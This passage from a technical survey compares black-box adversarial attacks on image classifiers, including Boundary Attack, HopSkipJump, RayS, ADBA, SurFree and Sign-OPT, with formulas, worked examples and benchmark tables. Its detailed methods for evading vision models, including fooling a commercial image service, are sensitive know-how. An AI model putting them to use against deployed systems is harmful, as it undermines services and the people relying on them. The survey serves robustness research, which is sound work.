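| SimBA | Accept-or-reject | One | 79.6% | 70.8% | 0.077 |

The three graded attacks did better than Square Attack and SimBA, and about as well as SignHunter. Chen and colleagues attribute the ranking to how many values each query changes. SimBA changes one value at a time, so 60 queries can alter at most 60 values, which also helps explain why its images look closest to the originals. SignHunter matched NES only by changing the images more.

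Square Attack did much better than Bandits when the attacks perturbed pixels, but worse when they perturbed a diffusion model's internal representation, although neither attack's decision rule had changed. One likely reason is that the advantage square perturbations have against convolutional networks may not carry over to that representation.

One result does divide the attacks by decision rule. Chen and colleagues compared using all 120 queries per step on the image with using about half of them to adjust the prompt that guides the diffusion model. All three accept-or-reject attacks did better with the split, and all three graded attacks did worse. For example, the model's remaining accuracy fell from 14.3% to 13.2% under SignHunter but rose from 12.6% to 16.3% under NES.

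This suggests that graded attackers gain more from extra queries on the image itself. Doubling the image queries from 60 to 120 provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It reduced the remaining accuracy by 48% for NES and 43% for ZOsignSGD, but by 36% to 37% for Bandits, SignHunter and Square Attack.

### The closest match to a controlled test

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared an accept-or-reject search with NES and CMA-ES under unusually similar conditions. All three attacks searched for a 32-by-32 colour pattern, which the attacker enlarged to cover the image. They used the same loss (cross-entropy), L-infinity budget and limit of 10,000 queries.

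The accept-or-reject search is called (1+1)-ES. At each step, the attacker adds random noise to the whole pattern and keeps the result if it is better. If more than a fifth of the candidates pass, the attacker makes the noise stronger; if fewer pass, weaker. Qiu and colleagues report these success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50:

| L-infinity budget | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
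| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |

NES beat (1+1)-ES at every budget, and also on Inception-v3 and VGG-16. At a budget of 0.05 on ResNet-50, (1+1)-ES averaged 89 queries per successful attack, compared with 533 for NES. But when failures count as 10,000 queries, the averages are 2,994 for (1+1)-ES and 1,496 for NES. NES lost its advantage in targeted attacks, where it succeeded on 4.2% of images, compared with 6.2% for (1+1)-ES and 77.1% for CMA-ES.

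However, the settings don't isolate the effect of the decision rule. NES had a population of one and 10,000 generations within a limit of 10,000 queries, which implies one query per update. If so, each slope estimate would have been very noisy, because the attacker had no second measurement to subtract. The noise strength in (1+1)-ES also changed during the attack, while NES kept a fixed learning rate.

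Accepting or rejecting candidates is also unlikely to be the only reason (1+1)-ES failed on 29% of images. The slowest version of Square Attack had a similar rule but succeeded on every image in Andriushchenko and colleagues' test with the same type of classifier, budget and query limit. This version changed scattered groups of pixels instead of the whole pattern, and used the margin loss.

The success of CMA-ES suggests that an attacker can do well without using the size of each response. Meunier and colleagues had expected CMA-ES to suit targeted attacks, which need more precision, and (1+1)-ES to suit untargeted ones. Qiu and colleagues found that CMA-ES had the highest success rate in both kinds of attack. They suggest its larger population may help it explore, but they didn't test this separately.

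### An experiment that would isolate the rule

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that keeps an attack's directions fixed and changes only its decision rule. SimBA would be a good starting point for one. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* leaves adaptive step sizes to future work, and *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) treats SimBA as a kind of gradient method that measures slopes in guessed directions.

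The experiment could compare four versions of SimBA:

| Version | What the attacker does with each direction | New queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tries plus, then minus if plus fails, and stays put if both fail | 1 or 2 |
| No rejection | Tries plus, and moves to minus if plus fails, even if minus is worse | 1 or 2 |
| Graded | Measures the slope with a small probe, moves in proportion to it and queries the new point | 2 |
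| Graded with rejection | Does the same, but goes back if the loss has risen | 2 |

Comparing the first two versions would show how much rejecting bad steps helps, since both use the same number of queries per direction. Comparing the second and third would show how much scaling the step helps, although they also differ in queries per direction. Every version would need the same images, loss, perturbation budget and order of directions. The experimenter would also need to tune each version's step size on separate images, because the calculation in the previous section shows that a twofold error can reverse the ranking.

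The same calculation predicts only a small advantage for graded steps when the attacker measures one direction at a time, so detecting it would take many images and several random orders of directions. A fifth version, in which the attacker measures 25 directions before each move, should show a much larger advantage.

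## How do attacks accept or reject changes when only the label is visible?

A label-only attacker can't measure a slope at most points, because any finite difference between labels is zero unless the probe crosses the decision boundary. Chen and Gu (2020) therefore conclude in *RayS* that such an attacker can find useful information only near the boundary.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, write the attack loss for an altered image $x'$ and an original $x$ in a form equivalent to

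$$L(x') = \begin{cases} \|x' - x\|_2 & \text{if the model misclassifies } x' \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss is infinite at the original image and after almost any small random change, because image classifiers generally withstand random noise. Label-only attackers therefore usually start from a misclassified image, where the loss is finite. This can be pure noise for an untargeted attack, or any image of the target class for a targeted one.

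The attacker has both the original image and the candidate, so it can compute the distance between them without a query. It needs a query only to check whether the model still misclassifies the candidate.

### Boundary Attack: sideways, then inwards

A random step seldom brings the image closer to the original, because in so many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the line between the two. On an ImageNet-sized input, a random step of 1% of the current distance reduces that distance only about 2.6% of the time. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, avoids this problem by splitting each candidate into two movements:

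1. Draw a random direction and scale it to a small fraction $\alpha$ of the current distance. Adjust the step so that the image stays equally far from the original. This is the sideways step.
2. Query the result. If the model classifies it correctly, discard it and draw again.
3. Otherwise, move a small fraction $\beta$ of the distance straight towards the original and query again. If the model still misclassifies the image, keep it. If not, return to the image from before the sideways step.

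The sideways step can move the image deeper into the misclassified region, which makes room for the step inwards, though it doesn't itself reduce the distance.

The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should leave the image misclassified. Brendel and colleagues reduce the sideways step size $\alpha$ when the share of successful steps is much lower than 50% and increase it when the share is close to 50% or higher. They adjust the inward step size $\beta$ in the same way, according to how often the inward steps succeed, and the attack has converged once $\beta$ is almost zero.

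A simple calculation (not from the paper) shows why the steps have to shrink. Suppose the boundary is perfectly flat, the shortest distance from the original to it is $r_*$, and the attacker is on the boundary at distance $r$. With $d$ colour values, a sideways step passes with probability

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sqrt{d}}{2\sqrt{(r/r_*)^2 - 1}}\right)$$

where $Q$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the number in brackets. For 150,528 values, this gives:

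| Current distance, relative to the shortest | Pass rate, sideways step of 1% | Pass rate, sideways step of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 49% |
| 2 | 13% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 43% |
| 1.1 | 0.001% | 34% |

Each accepted step also shortens the distance very little. At twice the shortest distance, a sideways direction one standard deviation better than average allows an inward step of at most 0.001% of the distance. With this rate recalculated as the distance shrinks, an attack needs about 220,000 accepted steps to get from twice the shortest distance to 1.1 times it.

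The real attack also converges slowly. Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, although far fewer were enough to make the perturbation almost invisible. The final perturbations were about as small as those from attacks that use the true gradient. The median squared change per colour value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for two of those attacks.

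### A yes-or-no answer becomes a rate

Boundary Attack accepts or rejects each candidate outright, but the pass rate over many candidates gives it a graded measure for adjusting step size. From a single query, the attacker can't tell whether a step was slightly or much too long. Over thirty queries, three passes justify a bigger reduction in step size than twelve would. The pass rate measures how the boundary lies around the current image, but it doesn't show which direction is best and affects only the lengths of later steps.

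Measuring a pass rate precisely also takes many candidates. If half of all candidates pass, the rate observed over 30 candidates has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points takes 100 candidates, and the true rate may change in the meantime.

In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) tested Boundary Attack with fewer than 15,000 queries and found the success statistics so noisy that using them to adjust step lengths did more harm than good. They switched to a simpler rule that shortens both steps as consecutive failures accumulate, then restores their original lengths after a success or 50 failures in a row. They found this very effective early on, but after about 10,000 queries it wasted candidates by returning to long steps too often. They don't report success rates for the two rules side by side.

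They do report how much the attack improves with better proposals. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, their version of Boundary Attack brought the perturbation within an L2 norm of 25.9 for 33% of 1,000 images after 15,000 queries. Drawing the sideways steps from smooth, low-frequency noise raised this to 57%. It rose to 85% when they also used a surrogate's gradient and concentrated the changes on pixels that still differed most from the original. The 25.9 limit is generous, at about five times the L2 budget used in most of the score-based tests.

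Since the rule needs only a yes or no, the attacker can use almost any condition as the test. Against Google's image-recognition service, Brunner and colleagues accepted a candidate only if the top label contained the word "bear" and no label mentioned a person or a face. They got the service to label a photograph of a person as a bear in 346 queries, although the perturbation was still visible.

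### SurFree: testing a few angles in each direction

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, in *SurFree*, try to gain more from each random direction. Their attacker starts on the boundary at distance $r$ from the original $x$. Let $u$ be the direction from the original to the current image and $v$ a random direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The candidates are

$$z(\theta) = x + r\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v)$$

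A candidate at angle $\theta$ is at distance $r\cos\theta$ from the original, so a larger angle brings it closer. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane of $u$ and $v$, one of these candidates is the boundary point nearest the original.

The attacker initially tries angles of 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10° and −10°, in that order, and stops at the first one that makes the model misclassify the image. Angles of ±30°, ±20° and ±10° reduce the distance by 13%, 6% and 1.5%, respectively. If all six fail, the attacker drops the direction and reduces the largest angle by 2% for the next one. After a success, the attacker increases the largest angle slightly.

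Suppose the distance is 10 and the first success is at −20°. That angle gives a distance of 9.40, but −30° has already failed, so the best angle lies between the two. The attacker finds it by binary search. If the boundary is at −24°, the final distance is about 9.14.

SurFree accepts or rejects each direction as a whole, then uses several yes-or-no answers to measure how far to move in it. It never estimates a gradient. On MNIST, Maho and colleagues also tested a version without the binary search. It used fewer queries per direction but performed as well as the full attack only at the beginning.

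On 350 ImageNet images with ResNet-18, they compared SurFree with three attacks that use batches of labels to estimate the boundary's orientation. The table shows the share of images with an L2 norm of at most 10:

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |

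Attacks that estimate a gradient make no progress while they collect labels for the estimate, which hurts them most when queries are few. QEBA, one of these attacks, overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, its perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree.

SurFree leads partly because it builds its proposed directions from wave patterns in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, while QEBA and GeoDA use waves that span the whole image. When Maho and colleagues gave SurFree whole-image waves too, it led for only about the first 800 queries.

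### RayS: one query to reject, about ten more to measure

RayS is for L-infinity budgets and searches the same sign patterns as SignHunter. The attacker compares directions by how far the image must move along each one before the label changes, instead of comparing scores at a fixed distance.

The attacker flips the signs in one block, then queries the new direction at the best distance found so far. If the model gives the correct label, the boundary must be further away in this direction, and the attacker rejects the flip after a single query. If the model misclassifies the image, the new direction is at least as good, and the attacker finds its boundary distance by binary search. That distance becomes the one to beat. The blocks get smaller as the attack proceeds, as in SignHunter. (The printed algorithm swaps the two branches of the binary search, so anyone implementing it should follow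 the description instead.)

The quick check assumes that the label changes only once along each line. If a line enters a misclassified region and leaves it again, the check can reject a direction with a closer boundary.

RayS has no step size or probe size to tune. Rejecting a change takes as few queries as in a score-based attack, but accepting one takes many more because RayS then runs a binary search for the boundary. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found in *ADBA* that this search took about ten queries on average to locate the boundary to within 0.001.

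### ADBA: comparing two directions at one distance

Wang and colleagues argue that most of this precision is unnecessary, because an attacker can tell which of two directions is better without knowing either distance exactly. In ADBA, the attacker flips two different blocks to make two candidate directions and queries both at the same distance, starting with the current best distance. If neither fools the model, the attacker keeps the old direction. If only one does, it becomes the new direction. If both do, the attacker tries other distances until one direction succeeds and the other fails.

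Suppose the current best distance is 0.40, and the boundary is at 0.23 in direction A and 0.34 in direction B. The attacker doesn't know the distances for A and B.

| Shared distance | Does A fool the model? | Does B fool the model? | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Yes | Yes | Tries halfway between 0 and 0.40 |
| 0.20 | No | No | Tries halfway between 0.20 and 0.40 |
| 0.30 | Yes | No | Keeps A and records 0.30 |

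The comparison takes ADBA six queries. RayS would need ten to measure A alone, one for the quick check and nine for the binary search. However, RayS would record a distance of 0.23, while ADBA records 0.30.

The attacker can do better than testing at the halfway point. If each direction independently fools the model with probability $p$, exactly one does so with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is largest, at one half, when $p$ is one half. An improved version, ADBA-md, therefore tests at the median of the likely boundary distances, which Wang and colleagues estimated in advance from other searches. With a success chance of one half each time, the attacker needs two comparisons on average, or four queries. In their experiments, ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair, including pairs rejected after the first two.

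With their published settings, the median is about 73% of the current best distance, so in the example the attacker would try 0.29 straight after 0.40 and choose A after four queries instead of six.

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per classifier, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. All three succeeded on at least 98.8% of images, so the means are comparable:

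| Classifier | RayS | ADBA | ADBA-md | Saving, ADBA-md over RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 470 | 237 | 198 | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,244 | 794 | 686 | 45% |
| Inception-v3 | 672 | 449 | 377 | 44% |
| ViT-B32 | 1,005 | 694 | 629 | 37% |
| DenseNet-161 | 734 | 486 | 458 | 38% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 670 | 361 | 311 | 54% |

Since RayS and ADBA flip similar blocks, most of the saving probably comes from measuring less. The binary search did help in the SurFree test, and one likely reason for the difference is that an attacker can recover the missing precision in ADBA but not in SurFree. If ADBA records 0.30 for a boundary at 0.23, the attacker can still make up the difference by testing later directions at shorter distances. SurFree makes each new direction perpendicular to up to 100 earlier ones, so an attacker who stops at too small an angle can't return to that direction soon.

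Because ADBA tolerates imprecision, it may replace a direction with a worse one. The attacker never checks whether the winning direction is better than the old one, whose true boundary may also be closer than the recorded distance. Wang and colleagues left out this check because it doubled the queries for very little improvement.

### CMA-ES: learning where to search from accepted candidates

The attacks described so far use an accepted candidate mainly as a new starting point. CMA-ES also uses it to change how the attacker draws the next candidates. Dong and colleagues adapted the simplest version, (1+1)-CMA-ES, which tests one candidate at a time.

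Their attacker draws random noise $z$ on a grid of 45 by 45 pixels, enlarges it to the size of the image, adds a small movement towards the original and queries the result. Each colour value $i$ on the grid has its own variance $c_i$, which sets how strongly the noise tends to change it. If the new image is closer to the original and the model still misclassifies it, the attacker accepts it and updates

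$$p \leftarrow (1 - a)\,p + \sqrt{a(2-a)}\,\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow (1 - b)\,c_i + b\,p_i^2$$

Here $p$ is a fading record of accepted noise, $\sigma$ is the overall noise strength, and $a$ and $b$ set how quickly old information fades. With $b = 0.1$, a value's variance rises from 1 to 1.3 if its entry in $p$ is 2, and falls from 1 to 0.901 if its entry is 0.1. The attacker changes only some of the values in each candidate and is more likely to pick those with a high variance.

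Over many acceptances, the search concentrates on the values that successful candidates changed most. Because the update squares $p_i$, the attacker learns which values to change but not whether to raise or lower them. Rejected candidates don't change the variances.

### DACES: a whole population with few queries

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) applies the full CMA-ES to label-only attacks. Its attack, DACES, draws 23 candidates per generation and ranks them by distance from the original, with a large penalty for any that the model classifies correctly. It then moves the centre of the distribution, weighting the candidate ranked $i$ in proportion to $\log 12 - \log i$, so the best counts about 1.4 times as much as the second best.

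Unlike the other attacks, DACES starts at the original image. The attacker keeps the distribution centred there and rapidly widens it until a candidate fools the model, then begins the normal updates.

The attacker saves queries by not testing all 23 candidates every time. At first, it queries only the candidate nearest the original, assuming that if this one fools the model, the more distant ones do too. Once the nearest candidate has failed, the attacker queries about six candidates per generation, and moves on to all 23 when at least three quarters of those six fail. This allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

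Duwe and colleagues attacked 200 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, using 30,000 queries per attack and measuring perturbation size with the L2 norm. They report the area under the curve of perturbation size against queries, so lower is better. An area of 120,000 means an average norm of 4 over the whole attack. The first column of results excludes the three of the seven ImageNet classifiers that were adversarially trained.

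| Attack | ImageNet, four undefended classifiers | ImageNet, all seven | CIFAR-100, four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 131,700 | 146,300 | 40,800 |
| HopSkipJump | 139,000 | 186,100 | 36,100 |
| Triangle Attack | 234,200 | 257,200 | 85,300 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 243,100 | 255,200 | 90,800 |
| CGBA | 248,800 | 303,500 | 32,000 |

DACES has the best average on ImageNet, but its lead over HopSkipJump falls from 21% to 5% without the adversarially trained classifiers. On CIFAR-100, DACES comes third. Duwe and colleagues claim it has the best average over the networks of both datasets, which is true if all the networks are pooled, but the much larger ImageNet areas dominate that average. The ranking also varies between classifiers. CGBA, which estimates the boundary's orientation, had the lowest area on VGG-16 and the vision transformer, but more than three times DACES's area on both ResNets.

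DACES did much better than (1+1)-CMA-ES on ImageNet, but its larger population may not be the reason, because the two attacks also start in different places. The larger population does save time, because an attacker can submit many candidates from one generation together, whereas (1+1)-CMA-ES has to wait for each answer before drawing the next candidate. DACES averaged 25 seconds per image on ImageNet, and (1+1)-CMA-ES averaged about 300.

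## How can a step be graded when only the label is visible?

A single label has no magnitude, but many labels from around the same point can be used to estimate a direction. Very close to the decision boundary, a short random movement leaves the image misclassified about half the time, and the boundary's orientation determines which movements do so. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use this to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. They see Boundary Attack's rejected candidates as a source of inefficiency. In their method, movements that leave the image correctly classified count as much toward the estimate as those that leave it misclassified.

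### HopSkipJump: averaging labels around one point

Each round has four steps:

1. Use binary search to move the current misclassified image towards the original until it is only just misclassified.
2. Query $B$ images a tiny distance $\delta$ away, in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1.
3. Average the directions, counting each with a plus sign if the model misclassified the probe and a minus sign if it didn't.
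4. Move along the average, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result.

With $\phi_b = 1$ for a misclassified probe and $-1$ for a correctly classified one, the average is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\,u_b$$

Suppose an image has only two values, the original is at (0, 0), and the model misclassifies everything above the height of 3. The current image is on the boundary at (4, 3), which is 5 from the original. The nearest boundary point is (0, 3), and the normal points straight up. The attacker sends six probes:

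| Probe direction | Misclassified? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | Yes | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | Yes | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| (0.28, 0.96) | Yes | (0.28, 0.96) |
| (−0.60, −0.80) | No | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | No | (0.96, 0.28) |
| (0.80, −0.60) | No | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| Average | | (0.21, 0.67) |

The vertical parts all add up and the horizontal parts largely cancel, so the average points 17° away from the true normal. If the attacker takes a step of length 5 along it, the image moves to (5.47, 7.78). A binary search along the line towards the original then finds the boundary at (2.11, 3), which reduces the distance to the original from 5 to 3.67. A perfect estimate would have reduced it to 3.35.

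With a real image, the attacker has to get extremely close to the boundary before probing. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, so a probe of length $\delta$ typically moves only about $\delta/388$ towards or away from it. If the image is much further from the boundary than that, nearly every probe returns the same label. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original image divided by the number of dimensions $d$. For L2 attacks, they continue the binary search until the remaining interval is $\delta/\sqrt{d}$, which takes 26 queries on an ImageNet-sized input.

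The probes must also be short because the boundary curves. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

$$1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S\|_2^2}$$

where $L$ limits the curvature and $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the margin at the boundary. Making $\delta$ proportional to $1/d$ stops this error from growing with the size of the image. The bound applies to the average over all possible sets of probes, so a single estimate can still be very noisy.

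To reduce the noise, the attacker subtracts the mean label from every label. If the model misclassifies 80 probes out of 100 (labeled +1) and correctly classifies the other 20 (labeled −1), the mean is 0.6. Each misclassified probe then gets a weight of 0.4 and each correctly classified one a weight of −1.6, so the rarer label counts for more per probe.

### Labels set the direction, trial sets the length

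HopSkipJump grades only the direction of its step, not the length. Every label has size 1 however steep the loss is, and the attacker rescales the average to length 1 anyway (or, for L-infinity attacks, keeps only its signs). In round $t$, the attacker first tries a step length equal to the current distance divided by $\sqrt{t}$, then applies an accept-or-reject test, halving the step until the label is wrong.

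This test doesn't check whether the image will end up closer to the original. Whether it does depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculate for a closely related attack. With $q$ perpendicular random directions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

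$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

On an ImageNet-sized input, an estimate from 100 probes has a cosine of about 0.02 with the right direction, so it is almost 89° off. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 59,000 probes.

A direction this poor can still be useful. Suppose the boundary is flat, the cosine is 0.02 and the step is as long as the current distance. If the image starts at 80 times the shortest possible distance, one step and the return to the boundary bring it to about 44 times (this calculation isn't from either paper). If it starts at 10 times, a step that again equals the current distance moves it out to 11.8 times. With a step of a fifth of the distance, which HopSkipJump tries first in round 25, it ends at 9.8 times.

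Shortening the steps over time is therefore important. Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges if the step in round $t$ is the current distance divided by $t^p$, with $p$ strictly between 0.5 and 1. But the proof assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient, and in practice the attack uses $p = 0.5$, just outside the proven range.

An attacker can also measure a suitable step length instead of trying a preset one. In *TtBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) combine the current direction with the estimated normal. They use binary search to find the weight on the normal that leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged, then use two thirds of that weight, which they observed to be close to the best choice.

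Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 classifier. The table shows the median L2 norm of the perturbation:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
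| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's untargeted perturbations were smaller after 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack's after 20,000. The targeted attack's perturbations were still far from the usual L2 budget of 5 at the end.

### Turning the distance along a ray into a loss

The second way to grade a step is to give the attacker a number to minimise. Let $\theta$ be a direction from the original image $x$, and let $g(\theta)$ be the distance at which the label first changes along it:

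$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \text{the model misclassifies } x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right\}$$

RayS and ADBA also minimise this distance, but over sign patterns. If the attacker allows any direction, $g$ usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so the attacker can estimate its slopes with finite differences, just as with scores. The Opt attack does this, but each value of $g$ requires a binary search, so estimating the slopes takes many queries. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted test, Opt's perturbations had a median L2 norm of 13.91 after 5,000 queries, about six times HopSkipJump's.

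Sign-OPT reduces the number of queries to one per direction by measuring only the sign of each slope. The attacker turns the ray slightly in a random direction $u$, from $\theta$ to $\theta + \sigma u$, and queries the point at the old distance $g(\theta)$. If the model classifies that point correctly, the boundary is further away along the new ray and the sign is plus; if not, the boundary is closer and the sign is minus. The attacker multiplies each $u$ by its sign, adds up the results (typically for 200 directions), and turns the ray in the direction opposite to the sum, using a line search to choose how far.

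RayS's quick check uses the same query as Sign-OPT, testing a new direction at the old distance. RayS uses the answer to decide whether to keep the new direction, while Sign-OPT combines it with 199 others.

An attacker who uses only the signs gets a cosine about 20% lower than exact slopes in the same directions would give. The loss is small for random directions because they are all about equally poor, but it is much larger if some directions are far better than others.

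Ma and colleagues get such a direction from the gradient of a surrogate's boundary distance. Binary search can't be differentiated, but they prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's margin at its own boundary point. Prior-Sign-OPT counts the surrogate's direction as one more vote. Prior-OPT adds up the random votes into a single direction, uses binary search to measure the slope along this direction and along the surrogate's, and weights each direction by its slope.

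Their formulas show how much the weighting matters. Suppose the surrogate's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the true gradient and the attacker uses 200 directions in total on an ImageNet-sized input. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then 0.029 for Sign-OPT, 0.043 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.202 for Prior-OPT. Even a perfect surrogate would give Prior-Sign-OPT a cosine of only 0.07, because the method gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as each of the others.

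In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate had a mean L2 norm of 5.7 after 5,000 queries, compared with 12.8 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 18.3 for Sign-OPT. The results depend on the surrogate. Against a vision transformer, Prior-OPT with a convolutional ResNet-50 surrogate did better than Sign-OPT at first but worse after 10,000 queries (5.2 against 4.6). Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, which combines convolutional and transformer features, lowered Prior-OPT's mean to 3.6. Prior-OPT's exact weighting also isn't always worth the extra queries. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-Sign-OPT overtook Prior-OPT by 5,000 queries and had a mean of 11.7 after 20,000, compared with 19.8 for Prior-OPT.

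### ARS-OPT: a measured step length and a memory

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* adds two things to Sign-OPT. The first is a memory, which lets the attacker combine new measurements with earlier ones, as in the accelerated graded method from optimisation theory. The second is a step length based on a measured slope. In each round of the paper's attack, ARS-OPT, the attacker:

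1. mixes the current ray direction $\theta$ with a memory direction $m$ to get a lookahead direction, $(1-\alpha)\theta + \alpha m$;
2. collects signs around the lookahead direction, as in Sign-OPT, and adds them up into one direction $v$;
3. uses binary search to measure how quickly the boundary distance changes along $v$;
4. moves from the lookahead direction against the measured slope, by the slope divided by a constant $\hat{L}$, to get the new $\theta$;
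5. updates $m$ from the same slope, scaled up to make up for the part of the gradient that $v$ misses.

The scaling factor in the last step is $d\,/\,\big(\tfrac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\big)$, or about 2,100 for 200 directions on an Inception-v4 input. It makes the second estimate correct on average, which the convergence proof requires.

ARS-OPT is thus a full graded update, in which labels determine both the direction and the length of the step. It also has the usual weakness of graded updates: the attacker has to choose $\hat{L}$, which should be at least as large as the true curvature limit.

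For a smooth, convex distance function, the paper proves that the gap to the best direction after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for a variant of Sign-OPT. The proof covers an idealised version of the attack, and the distance to a real classifier's boundary may not be convex.

PARS-OPT adds surrogate directions in the same way as Prior-OPT. Versions with names ending in "-S" draw the random directions from a smaller space of 56 by 56 pixels. The table gives mean L2 norms for attacks on Inception-v4 over 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacks with surrogates use two surrogate models.

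| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Prior-OPT | 13.4 | 3.1 | 21.4 | 18.0 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.9 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 12.3 |
| PARS-OPT-S | 20.5 | 3.5 | 15.3 | 8.3 |

The memory and the measured step length didn't help in the untargeted attack without surrogates, where ARS-OPT finished slightly behind Sign-OPT. They helped in the targeted attack and against Swin Transformer, where the untargeted mean after 10,000 queries fell from 9.9 to 7.2. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the same mean fell from 35.7 to 24.0, and to 8.4 for PARS-OPT with two surrogates.

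The smaller search space made a bigger difference on Inception-v4 than either addition. It has 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203, so if the useful part of the gradient lay entirely within it, the same number of probes would give a cosine 5.3 times as high.

### Which pixels get a reliable answer?

An estimate with a low overall cosine can be much more reliable at some pixels than at others. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* (2026) argues that with few queries, the probes give reliable guidance for only a small set of important pixels, while random fluctuations dominate the rest.

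A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, supports this. With 100 probes on an ImageNet-sized input and a flat boundary, the estimate has the right sign 50.8% of the time for a colour value of typical (root-mean-square) sensitivity. For a value 50 times as sensitive, the sign is right about 85% of the time. But at most 60 of the 150,528 values can be that sensitive, because that many would account for the entire length of the gradient.

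The paper's remedy, sensitivity-aware rescaling, uses the current perturbation. Important pixels tend to have moved further from their original values because their estimates agree from one round to the next, while the movements of unimportant pixels partly cancel. The attacker therefore uses the size of each pixel's change to measure its importance, reduces the change where importance is low and shifts the perturbation towards more important regions. The paper reports smaller perturbations for the same number of queries. The measure takes little extra work because the attacker already has the perturbation, but early in an attack it may reflect noise as much as sensitivity.

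*SeRI* (Wang et al., 2026) instead uses queries to measure importance. The attacker makes two versions of the current perturbation, one with the change in a region scaled up and one with it scaled down, and compares how far away the boundary is for each. The attacker then splits the region and repeats the comparison on the parts, which gives each pixel a continuous sensitivity score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perturbation covers two regions equally and that the loss is linear, falling three times as fast per unit of change in the first region as in the second. The perturbation reaches the boundary at an L2 norm of 3.54. Scaling up its first-region part by 20% lowers the norm needed to 3.40, while scaling that part down by 20% raises it to 3.77. The attacker learns that the first region should get more of the perturbation, and the gap between the two norms indicates how much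 this matters. If both regions were equally sensitive, either change would make the norm slightly larger.

SeRI works on top of other label-only attacks and reportedly made leading ones considerably more efficient on two datasets, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. It measures something closer to local sensitivity than SPARC does, because it strengthens or weakens a perturbation that already works, while SPARC hides regions.

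### Do sign flips also estimate a gradient?

RayS never averages labels, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) argues that its sign flips nevertheless approximate the sign of the gradient. The paper's first theorem concerns sign patterns drawn at random. To find, with probability $1 - p$, at least one whose cosine with the gradient is $\zeta$ or more, it is enough to draw

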